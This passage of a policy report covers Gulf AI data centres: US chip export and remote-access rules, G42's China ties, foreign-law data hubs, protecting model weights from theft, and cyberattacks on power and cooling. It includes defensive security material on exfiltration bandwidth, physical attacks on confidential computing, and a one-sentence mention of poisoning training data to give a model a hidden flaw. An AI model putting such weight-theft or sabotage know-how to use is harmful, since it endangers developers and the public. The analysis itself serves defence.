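Licence-free access reduces American oversight. With a licence, BIS can set conditions for a particular site and refuse the next shipment if the company breaks them. Now that G42 can import without one, BIS must rely more on its general rules and on the UAE's own export controls, although it can still withdraw the approval. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees that the change weakens protection and considers some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 benefits directly from the exemption, and the public cannot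 inspect its compliance record.

### How chips or computing power could reach China

China could benefit from a Gulf data centre even if the chips stay there. A Chinese company could rent the computers over the internet, or pay a company from another country to train a model on them. Smugglers could also ship the chips to China.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that smuggling would be easy to catch because the newest chips come in huge, heavy racks that an inspector could count. The argument is good for a large, known site if someone does count them, but weaker for older servers and small resellers, and it does not apply to remote access.

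Until recently, American law on remote access was unclear. BIS used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, because the seller shipped nothing to the customer. In May 2025 it warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that chips would train models for Chinese companies and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company with an ordinary Chinese customer could reasonably conclude that the warning did not apply to it.

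The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter files a report.

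The threshold is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips calculate. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2023, counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the limit. Chinese companies would exceed it by renting an eighth of Humain's first 6,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and probably far fewer, because those chips are much faster than the H100. BIS adds connected sites together, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the limit.

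The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Riyadh opened with only Saudi customers and later took on a large Chinese one, BIS would treat the change as a new transfer that needs its permission. The owner or operator must apply even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that American operators are not exempt. Data centres that already sold large amounts of computing to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

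Exporters have to find out who a foreign data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that they should keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The checks must also cover customers from outside China that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. A Gulf operator that promises its tenants secrecy may therefore be unable to buy chips.

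There are good reasons to doubt that Washington will enforce the rule firmly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer power over cloud computing, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale's lawyers question whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule without that law. BIS also took the unusual step of announcing, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads that as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

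The best-documented recent suspicions of chip diversion concern Southeast Asia. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because of the risk that chips would reach unauthorised users, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The November rule also names five countries where the risk of diversion is higher than normal, none of them in the Gulf. That is mildly reassuring, but few of the newest chips have been at Gulf sites long enough for a case to arise.

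Washington has weakened its own argument by letting some chips go to China directly. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for some less advanced chips. Arab News published *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) in November, the day after the remote-access rule took effect. Diversion from the Gulf matters most for the newest chips, which China still cannot buy freely. A Gulf government may also wonder why it should turn away Chinese customers whom American companies are allowed to supply.

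### G42's promises on China

G42 had close commercial ties with China before it turned to American partners. It used Huawei equipment, worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI during the pandemic and held a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, alleging links to Chinese military companies and intelligence services. G42 denied the allegations. The commercial ties are well established, but there is much less public evidence for the alleged intelligence links.

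G42 said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In 2024 it disposed of its Huawei equipment and its ByteDance stake, according to *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the cryptocurrency site CoinGape. But Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company also linked to Sheikh Tahnoun, took over G42's China-focused fund. If so, part of G42's separation from China moved investments to a related company, and Sheikh Tahnoun kept an interest in them. The separation would still reduce the risk of Chinese equipment in G42's data centres, which matters more for chip security.

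The promises became part of a contract in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. Although the agreement is called intergovernmental, its main duties are between the two companies. G42 gave Microsoft commitments on security, customers and export rules, and Microsoft told Reuters that it could enforce them through arbitration in London.

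This gives Microsoft a reason and a means to check on G42 from the inside, which a BIS officer rarely has. But Microsoft is also G42's shareholder and business partner, and it would lose money and goodwill in Abu Dhabi if it publicly accused G42 of a breach. It would probably try to settle the matter quietly first.

No independent audit of G42's compliance is public. Its defenders can point out that officials with access to intelligence kept approving more chips for the UAE. The early approvals were for Microsoft's own operations, so they show trust in Microsoft, but not necessarily in G42. Microsoft said in November 2025 that Biden-era licences had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, and that new licences in September 2025 covered another 60,400. The approvals of November 2025 and July 2026 were for G42 itself, but they came from an administration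 whose president's family was in business with G42's chairman. A regular inspection report, even with the sensitive details removed, would be better evidence of compliance than either set of approvals.

### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia has a different answer to worries about its legal system. Under its proposed Global AI Hub Law, foreign governments and companies could keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. The communications regulator, CST, published a draft in April 2025 with three kinds of hub:

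| Hub | Who uses it | What would bring in foreign law |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and systems | An agreement between the two governments |
| Extended | An operator serving customers under a foreign country's law | An agreement between the two governments, and one with the operator |
| Virtual | Customers of an approved Saudi-based provider | Saudi designation of the foreign state whose law covers the customers' content |

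A private hub is the most like an embassy, because only the foreign state uses the data centre. An extended hub would suit an American cloud company with many tenants, but the US government would first have to sign an agreement. A virtual hub would be the easiest to set up, because a customer could use an ordinary Saudi data centre, but it would give the least protection, because foreign law would cover only the customer's content. Model weights that a tenant uploaded would probably count as content, but the building, staff and electricity supply would stay under Saudi law.

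The law's current status is unconfirmed. The communications ministry's August 2026 catalogue advertises it to investors, but the law needs a royal decree and publication in the official gazette, Umm al-Qura, to be in force. A company should ask the ministry for the decree, the gazette notice and the implementing regulations, and treat the hubs as a proposal until it has all three.

American export rules would apply even to a working hub. A hub under French law that used Nvidia chips, for example, would still need Washington's permission for them. If Saudi Arabia offered an extended hub to China, any sizeable cluster of American chips inside it would conflict with the November rule.

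### Data embassies in Bahrain and the UAE

The model for these schemes is Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, where Estonia keeps copies of important state records under a 2017 treaty so its government can keep working if an invader or a cyberattack disables its computers at home. Luxembourg's police may not enter the Estonian part of the data centre without Estonia's consent. This arrangement is much easier to apply to a small, friendly state's backup files than to a foreign company's most valuable AI model.

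Bahrain passed a similar law long before Saudi Arabia drafted its own. Legislative Decree 56 of 2018 places data that foreign customers keep in Bahraini data centres under the law and courts of the customer's own country. Like the Saudi virtual hub, the decree covers only the data, so the building remains under Bahraini law. A company would still need an American licence to bring in advanced chips, because Bahrain remains in Country Group D:4.

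The UAE has used agreements with individual governments. In February 2025 it agreed with France to develop "virtual data embassies" in both countries, as part of a wider deal on AI. Such an agreement protects only what its text covers, and an American company cannot rely on one made with France.

Abu Dhabi and Dubai also have financial free zones with their own courts and commercial law. Abu Dhabi's zone applies English common law directly. A company can use these courts for a dispute over a lease or an unpaid bill if the contract provides for it. But federal criminal law still applies inside the zones, and a data centre elsewhere in the country would remain under UAE jurisdiction even if its contracts were signed in a zone.

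### What a promise of foreign law is worth

The promise is most useful against routine demands, which are probably the most common ones a tenant would face. If a local prosecutor or a business rival asks a Bahraini court for a customer's files, the judge has a rule that sends the request elsewhere. The operator also has a lawful reason to refuse, and local officials who want to protect the country's reputation have reason to back the operator.

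Legal protection for a data centre is worth much less when rulers think that national security is at stake. If police in Luxembourg broke into Estonia's server room there, Estonia could go to independent courts. In Saudi Arabia or the UAE, the ruler appoints the judges, and the security services that a company would ask them to restrain answer to the same ruler. The government could also repeal the law by decree. A treaty is harder to abandon, because breaking it would offend another state, which is better placed than a company to complain.

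Even if a server has legal immunity, the host country can still withhold power, permits or visas. A useful agreement would therefore cover those as well as the data, and set a notice period long enough for the tenant to move its work and wipe the machines.

Arbitration abroad gives the promise some force. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain have joined the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. A company that won against a state-owned landlord could try to collect from the landlord's commercial property in London or New York. Collecting from the state itself is harder because governments have immunity unless they waive it, so the contract should include a waiver. American investors in Bahrain can also bring claims under an investment treaty, but as of 2025 the United States had no such treaty with Saudi Arabia or the UAE.

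An arbitration award could compensate a company for a broken lease or a raised tariff. It would do little for a developer whose model weights had been copied by the host state's security services, because no tribunal can undo the copying. Protection against that risk depends more on whether the host state can access the weights than on whose law forbids it.

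## Protecting model weights from theft and spying

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to paying customers, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out. A large model might have a trillion weights, which take up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each. A single server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs has just enough memory to hold them, so the thief doesn't need a data centre. The developer may never notice the theft, because it still has the original.

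### What there is to steal

Besides the finished weights, a training site stores checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that the developer saves regularly so that it can resume the run after a failure. A checkpoint from late in the run is almost as useful to a thief as the final version. The site also holds training data, which may include material that experts wrote for the developer and that no rival can download.

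Research methods are harder to protect than either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them. The methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart said that a valuable secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code. Defences that look for huge files leaving the building will not catch the theft of something that small.

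An inference site holds fewer secrets than a training site, but it still holds the weights. When OpenAI serves Adnoc from the UAE, the weights of its GPT models will have to be there. So will Adnoc staff's questions and the answers, at least while the computers are processing them.

### What an "inference only" rule would change

Some of these risks would disappear if a developer ran finished models in the Gulf but trained them elsewhere. The US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came close to requiring this. Approved companies would have needed permission to train the most capable closed models outside a short list of allied countries, which included no Gulf state. BIS has since rescinded the rule, so any such limit would now have to come from a confidential chip licence, a contract or the developer's own policy.

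A rule allowing only inference in the Gulf would keep checkpoints, training data and most research methods out of the region. It would also prevent sabotage of a training run there, such as an intruder altering the data to give the model a hidden flaw. Most importantly, it could keep unreleased models out, so a thief would get a model already on sale, which the developer will probably replace within months.

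The rule would not protect users' conversations or the weights of the models in use. In one respect, those weights are harder to guard at an inference site than at a training site, because the developer can disconnect a training cluster from the internet, but an inference cluster has to stay online to answer customers. Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under the strictest security.

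The line between training and inference is also blurred. In one common form of training, a model attempts thousands of tasks, software grades the attempts, and the developer uses the results to adjust the weights. A Gulf cluster that handled only the attempts could still count as an inference site, even though it would be running an unreleased model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) therefore groups inference for research with training as especially sensitive. A rule allowing only models already on sale would be clearer than a ban on "training".

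### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines the five security levels usually used to judge how well weights are protected. Each level is matched to a more capable attacker than the last.

| Level | Whom the defences should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
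| SL2 | A lone professional hacker | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Leading developers seem to have reached about SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most of them were between SL2 and SL3, and said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

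On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

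Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its defences were not enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said no leading developer had reached the required level of security, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). According to the Israeli news site Ynet, a spokesperson said Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. There is no public evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

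These ratings apply to whole companies, and a company's security could be weaker in a building it doesn't control. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but RAND's typical insider at that level isn't backed by a government. In Abu Dhabi, the landlord's technicians work for a group chaired by the national security adviser. A developer that wants protection from its host as well as from criminals should therefore aim for at least SL4 there, a level that no leading developer is known to have reached anywhere.

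### Four ways in

A report by Nevo and colleagues identified 38 methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Most involve the network, staff, equipment or building.

Location matters least for attacks over the network. A hacker in Beijing can reach a server in Virginia as easily as one in Abu Dhabi, and AI is making such attacks faster. The time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A Gulf site adds some risk because state-linked telecoms companies carry its traffic. If the developer encrypts that traffic properly, these companies can see how much data leaves and when, but not what it contains. The larger danger is a connection between the Gulf site and the developer's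 American systems, which an intruder could use to move from one to the other.

Staff are a weak point in both the United States and the Gulf. Thiergart cited a Chinese engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, though there is no report that it copied the weights. The risk is greater in the Gulf because the state has more power over the people who work at the site. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners who need the government's permission to stay, and an Emirati or Saudi employee may have family within reach of the security services. An American company would also struggle to check the background of a technician who has worked in several countries, and it could not count on the host country's police to answer honestly.

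Gulf and American sites differ less in their risk of receiving tampered equipment. Both use chips from the same factories, so a flaw planted during manufacturing could reach either. But equipment bound for the Gulf also passes through foreign customs and local contractors, which gives spies more chances to alter it. The developer can inspect servers on arrival and while they are in use, provided its own staff do it. It also has to check replacement parts, cables and network equipment, which keep arriving for as long as the site is open.

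Physical security is clearly worse in the Gulf than in the United States. Whoever controls a data centre's building can enter at night, switch off a camera, or send in a maintenance crew that includes an intelligence officer. A landlord that did this in Texas would risk prosecution by a government that wants to protect the developer, whereas in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh the intruder might be working for the government.

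The risk of spying begins during construction. In the 1980s American officials discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. The United States eventually replaced the top floors, using American workers and materials. There is no evidence that anyone has bugged a Gulf data centre this way, but Khazna is constructing the buildings at Stargate UAE, and a future tenant could not easily inspect the inside of the walls.

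### The hosts' record

The best-proven spying case against a Gulf host country took place in California. Ahmad Abouammo worked at Twitter's San Francisco office from 2013 to 2015. He managed media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa, which gave him access to a tool that showed users' private details, according to Collins (2026). He passed confidential information about Saudi dissidents to a Saudi official, who wired him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a case summary on the federal public defenders' website. US prosecutors accuse a second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, of looking up thousands of accounts. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia and has never stood trial.

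A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but told the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors should have brought one of the charges, falsifying an invoice to obstruct the investigation, in Seattle, where he was living at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The docket in SCOTUSblog's *Abouammo v. United States* shows that the justices had agreed to consider only that question, so the ruling did not overturn his conviction for spying.

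The case shows that Saudi officials were willing to pay an insider at an American technology company, and that keeping the data in America did not protect it. It is weak evidence about whether they could steal model weights, because Abouammo looked up individual people with a tool he had for his job. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a technician who reads dissidents' conversations with a chatbot. A host government may want those conversations more than the weights.

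The UAE's spying has been more technically ambitious. In 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, in which the UAE hired more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives to hack for it from Abu Dhabi. They worked first for an American contractor and then for DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. Their targets included rival governments, human rights activists and some Americans. In 2021 three of the former operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges of breaking hacking and export-control laws.

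Through Project Raven, the UAE bought hacking skills it had not developed itself and used them against citizens of a friendly country. On RAND's scale, that makes it a more serious attacker than a criminal gang. But the known targets were political, and there is no public evidence that the group stole commercial technology. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran a DarkMatter subsidiary called Pegasus, which analysed large amounts of data. That is a good reason to ask who at G42 would have access to a tenant's machines, but it does not show that G42 took part in the hacking.

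Gulf governments have less reason than China to steal weights, because they can already buy access to the same models and could lose their supply of chips if they were caught. But if a state ran a stolen copy itself, the developer could not see what its security services asked the model or cut off their access. The threat of losing chips also deters theft only if the developer or the US government would notice it.

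### Chinese and Iranian spies in the region

A Gulf site also has to withstand other countries' spies. In 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with working for a group tied to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into companies that manage other businesses' computer systems, then used that access to reach customers in at least 12 countries, including the UAE and the United States. The two men have not been tried. If the charges are right, Chinese hackers have already used the kind of route that could lead from a data centre operator to its tenants. They also used it in America, so the case does not show that the Gulf is easier to penetrate.

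The worry about China in the Gulf is mostly about local access. The Cipher Brief's *The Trump AI Deals in the Gulf* described Republican and Democratic fears in 2025 of a Chinese "backdoor" to advanced chips and data in the UAE. Chinese companies still do a lot of business in the region, including in telecoms. This gives Chinese intelligence more people to recruit and more equipment to exploit than it would have near a site in Texas, but no public case links this presence to a stolen AI model.

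Iran has also spied on its neighbours' computer systems for years. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro reported that the Iranian group APT34 was stealing login details from government networks in the UAE and elsewhere in the Gulf. Stolen government logins could help a hacker impersonate an official or a contractor with business at the data centre. The logins alone would not give access to a well-run AI cluster, and there is no public evidence that Iran has tried to steal model weights from one.

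### Slowing down a theft

A model's size helps to protect it, because a huge file takes time to send. Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the speed of the outgoing connection gives the minimum time a thief would need to send them out.

| Speed of outgoing data | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
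| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the weights in under half an hour. At 100 megabits a second, the security team would have almost two days to react. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore calls for a physical cap on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. With a low enough cap, the theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it.

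A training site can accept a very low cap on outgoing data because it has to send out little besides progress reports. It can move the finished weights on encrypted drives under guard, as the draft standard proposes for large transfers. An inference site needs far more capacity. If a million people were each receiving 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at 4 bytes per token, the site would have to send 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need about 12 days to send 2 TB. Compressing the weights to half a byte per number first would cut that to about three days, but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

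Anthropic has limited outgoing data since 2025. That May, it described the limits, along with a requirement for two people to authorise some actions, as protection against thieves who do not work for a state. Software still enforced the limits at the start of 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, whereas SL4 requires hardware to do so. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much has changed, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out details that could help an attacker.

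Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since 2 TB fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A landlord could also run a second cable that bypasses them. The limits therefore protect well against a hacker in another country but poorly against whoever controls the building.

### Keeping the keys in another country

Encryption can make a stolen drive useless. The developer stores encrypted weights in the Gulf and keeps the key on a computer in the United States. When a Gulf server starts up, the American computer remotely checks that the server has genuine chips running approved software, and only then sends the key. If the host seized the site, the developer could refuse to send more keys. The host could not then read the drives, as long as the running machines had lost power or the developer had wiped them first.

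Encrypted weights are vulnerable while in use because a chip has to decrypt them first. Chipmakers try to solve this with confidential computing, which keeps the decrypted data inside a protected part of the hardware. In principle, neither the data centre's staff nor the software that manages the server can read it. A developer could then run its model on someone else's machine without trusting the owner.

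In 2025 researchers including Daniel Genkin of Georgia Tech showed that this protection can fail when an attacker has physical access to the server. Nvidia, AMD and Intel made the affected products, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. The researchers had warned the three companies between April and August. All three acknowledged the findings and were reportedly considering countermeasures, according to CyberInsider. It gave a rogue data-centre employee as an example of a possible attacker.

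Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues point out that commercial confidential computing is not designed to withstand physical attacks. It still helps against hackers who get in over the network and against staff who cannot physically reach the hardware. But in the Gulf, the developer's landlord has the best physical access and is also the party the developer most needs to keep out. A developer should therefore not accept confidential computing as proof that its landlord cannot read the weights.

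The research took place in a laboratory, and nobody has publicly reported a theft of model weights by this method. A thief in a working data centre would also need time alone with the machines. Locked cages, seals and cameras make that harder, provided people loyal to the developer watch the cameras. The draft standard calls for chips that can detect tampering and erase their secrets. Such features take years to develop. The standard lists gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the first chips Humain has ordered.

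### Guards and inspectors

Technology cannot keep the landlord out, so the developer needs its own people on site. Under the draft standard, only people with the highest level of vetting could enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. In the Gulf, the developer would have to send most of these people from abroad and pay them enough to stay. The host could reduce their number by refusing to renew their visas. A lease could let the developer shut down and wipe the machines whenever too few of its vetted staff were present.

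Outside inspectors could check that all this was happening. To be useful, they would need to arrive without warning, open any rack and compare the equipment with the original order. They should also report to someone other than the landlord. No Gulf government has publicly agreed to such inspections. The UAE has made related promises, but they give a developer little assurance unless someone can check them. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House said in 2025 that the UAE had promised "stringent measures" to control access to American technology. In November 2026 the UAE was one of nine American partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

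### Are American sites any safer?

Supporters of Gulf sites can fairly reply that American ones are poorly protected too. If China can already steal weights from a company at SL3, it does not need to steal them from a site in Abu Dhabi. A new Gulf campus might even be more secure than an old American building, because shielded rooms and controlled entrances are easier to include from the start. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead told The National that the UAE could gain an advantage by investing in data centres that "proved to be extremely safe".

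The reply is strongest when American security is very bad. Suppose a developer's American sites have a 50% chance of losing the weights to China in a given year, and a Gulf site would have an independent 5% chance. Adding the Gulf site raises the total risk only from 50% to 52.5%. If the developer cut the American risk to 1%, the same Gulf site would raise the total from 1% to about 6%, and most of the danger would come from the Gulf. These figures are illustrative, but they show that sending a copy abroad adds more risk when a company protects its weights well at home.

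The comparison also leaves out the risk from the host country. An American site may be open to Chinese hackers, but Emirati or Saudi intelligence does not control physical access to it. A developer that moves weights to the Gulf still faces the risk from China and adds one from the host. Better software can reduce the risk from Chinese hackers at every site, but the risk from the host will remain for as long as the host can reach the chips and the chips cannot resist physical attack.

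The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5 even in the United States. The task force behind the draft standard hopes to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029, after the first Gulf clusters are due to open. Its draft says that some of the requirements cannot be added to a building at short notice, and that private companies may need the government's help with vetting staff. Rosen also wants Washington to share classified threat assessments with companies. American officials could do both more easily for a site in Texas than for one in Abu Dhabi.

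## Cyberattacks on power, cooling and cloud systems

An attacker can stop a data centre without attacking its chips directly, because the chips depend on electricity, cooling, a network and the staff accounts that control them. Much of the power and cooling equipment is run by industrial control systems, which are computers that operate machinery. The most common kind is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and then opens a valve, starts a pump or trips a circuit breaker.

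| Target | What an attacker could do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Open circuit breakers at a substation | Batteries for some minutes, then generators |
| Backup power | Stop the generators from starting or taking over the load | Staff who can start them by hand |
| Cooling controls | Stop pumps or chillers, or show false temperatures | Spare pumps, separate sensors |
| Building management | Switch off ventilation, lock doors, set off fire systems | Local switches and keys |
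| Operator's accounts | Shut down servers, delete data, lock out administrators | A second person's approval, offline backups |
| Network | Flood the connections or misdirect traffic | Several carriers, traffic filtering |

A network attack would cut users off from an AI service, but a training run could continue because its data is already in the building. An intruder with an administrator's password is more dangerous, because they can shut down thousands of servers with ordinary commands. Among large British organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in public-facing software or remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

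### From a cooling failure to a stopped training run

Suppose a hacker uses a maintenance contractor's password to reach the cooling controls of a 100 MW building, turns off the chillers and makes the control room's screens show normal temperatures. The pumps keep moving water past the chips, but nothing cools the water. If the pipes hold 500 cubic metres, the water warms by 20 degrees Celsius in seven minutes. If the pumps stopped too, the chips would overheat much sooner, because each server holds very little liquid.

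Operators have less time to react to a cooling failure with AI equipment than with ordinary servers. An AI rack draws 30 to 100 kilowatts, compared with 3 to 10 for traditional web computing, according to World Economic Forum figures in The Tribune. As the chips heat up, they slow down and then shut down to avoid damage. Losing one hall can stall the whole training run.

In August 2023 a dip in the grid's voltage, rather than a cyberattack, tripped chillers at a Microsoft data centre near Sydney. The three people on the night shift could not restart them all in time, and Microsoft had to switch off servers.

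Once the site is cool and the staff trust the controls again, the developer can resume training from the last checkpoint, as developers often do after interruptions. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware, yet the computers still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

Checkpoints limit how much work the developer loses, but not how long the site stays shut. On Epoch AI's gigawatt site, which costs $8.5 billion a year, losing half an hour of computing costs about $490,000. Each day of closure costs about $22 million after subtracting the cost of unused electricity, so twelve days would cancel a year's saving from the Saudi cloud tariff.

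An intruder with administrator access could also delete the checkpoints, so the developer needs a copy that the site's administrators cannot erase, preferably in another country. A cap on outbound bandwidth that slows the theft of weights also slows sending this copy abroad. A training checkpoint is much larger than the finished model because it also holds running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, it could be about 14 TB, which takes about three hours to send at 10 gigabits a second but 13 days at 100 megabits a second. Carrying encrypted drives to a guarded vault lets the developer back up checkpoints without raising the cap.

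If a cyberattack shuts down a data centre, a company can keep inference running by sending users' requests to another site abroad, provided the law allows the data to leave the country. Oscar Monrio de la Herran, a finance technology executive, points out in Computer Weekly's *AI infrastructure investment in the Middle East enters a new geopolitical reality* that rules keeping sensitive data inside a country limit these options in a crisis. An Emirati bank or ministry that must keep its data in the UAE may have to wait for a local site to reopen.

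### Shamoon and Triton

The Gulf's most destructive known cyberattack hit Saudi Aramco on 15 August 2012, when many staff were away for a religious holiday. Malicious software called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 office computers. Aramco disconnected its networks and took more than a week to restore the main ones. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility. American officials blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

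Oil production continued during the Shamoon attack because Aramco ran its wells and plants on separate systems. A similar attack would cause a cloud company more trouble, because it needs its administrators' computers to deliver its product. Even if the malware left every GPU untouched, the company might have no safe way to assign work to them.

The Triton attack of 2017 did less damage and hurt nobody, but it was more dangerous. Hackers got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, which press reports identified as Petro Rabigh. This separate set of controllers shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The hackers were installing software that could have disabled this protection, but they triggered emergency shutdowns in June and August. The second shutdown led investigators to the malware.

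The US government traced Triton to a Russian state research institute, though some observers had first suspected Iran. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, and in 2022 prosecutors unsealed charges against one of its employees, who has not stood trial. Triton showed that a separate safety system isn't enough if hackers can reach it from the rest of the plant. In a data centre, the chips' built-in temperature limits add protection, but pumps, transformers and generators depend on their own protective controls.

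Khaleej Times' Arabic edition reported a Dubai security consultant's claim that a new version of Shamoon had infected about 15,000 computers in the Saudi energy industry on 24 January 2026. One consultant's account is not enough to establish that the attack happened.

### Cyber operations during the 2026 war

Pro-Iranian groups began claiming cyberattacks within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February. By 2 March, the security company CloudSEK had recorded attempts against ten financial institutions and seven aviation and logistics companies across the region, according to The National's *Missile attacks and cyber hacks* (2026). Most claims were of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until ordinary users cannot reach it. Analysts had not verified any deep break-in at that point, and CloudSEK could not link the claims to the Iranian government.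 Some Emirati banking services failed on 2 March. The cause was not public, but it may have been physical damage, since Amazon had just reported a fire at a UAE data centre after objects struck it.

By April, hackers were making more serious claims, including break-ins at banks, aviation systems and police-linked platforms, though many were unverified, according to the Emirati security company Cypherleak in The National's *Iranian cyber attacks move from disruptive to complex threats in Gulf* (2026). Cypherleak found that the number of relevant posts by hackers about Saudi Arabia on the messaging service Telegram rose from 55 to about 872, but this count does not measure how many attacks succeeded.

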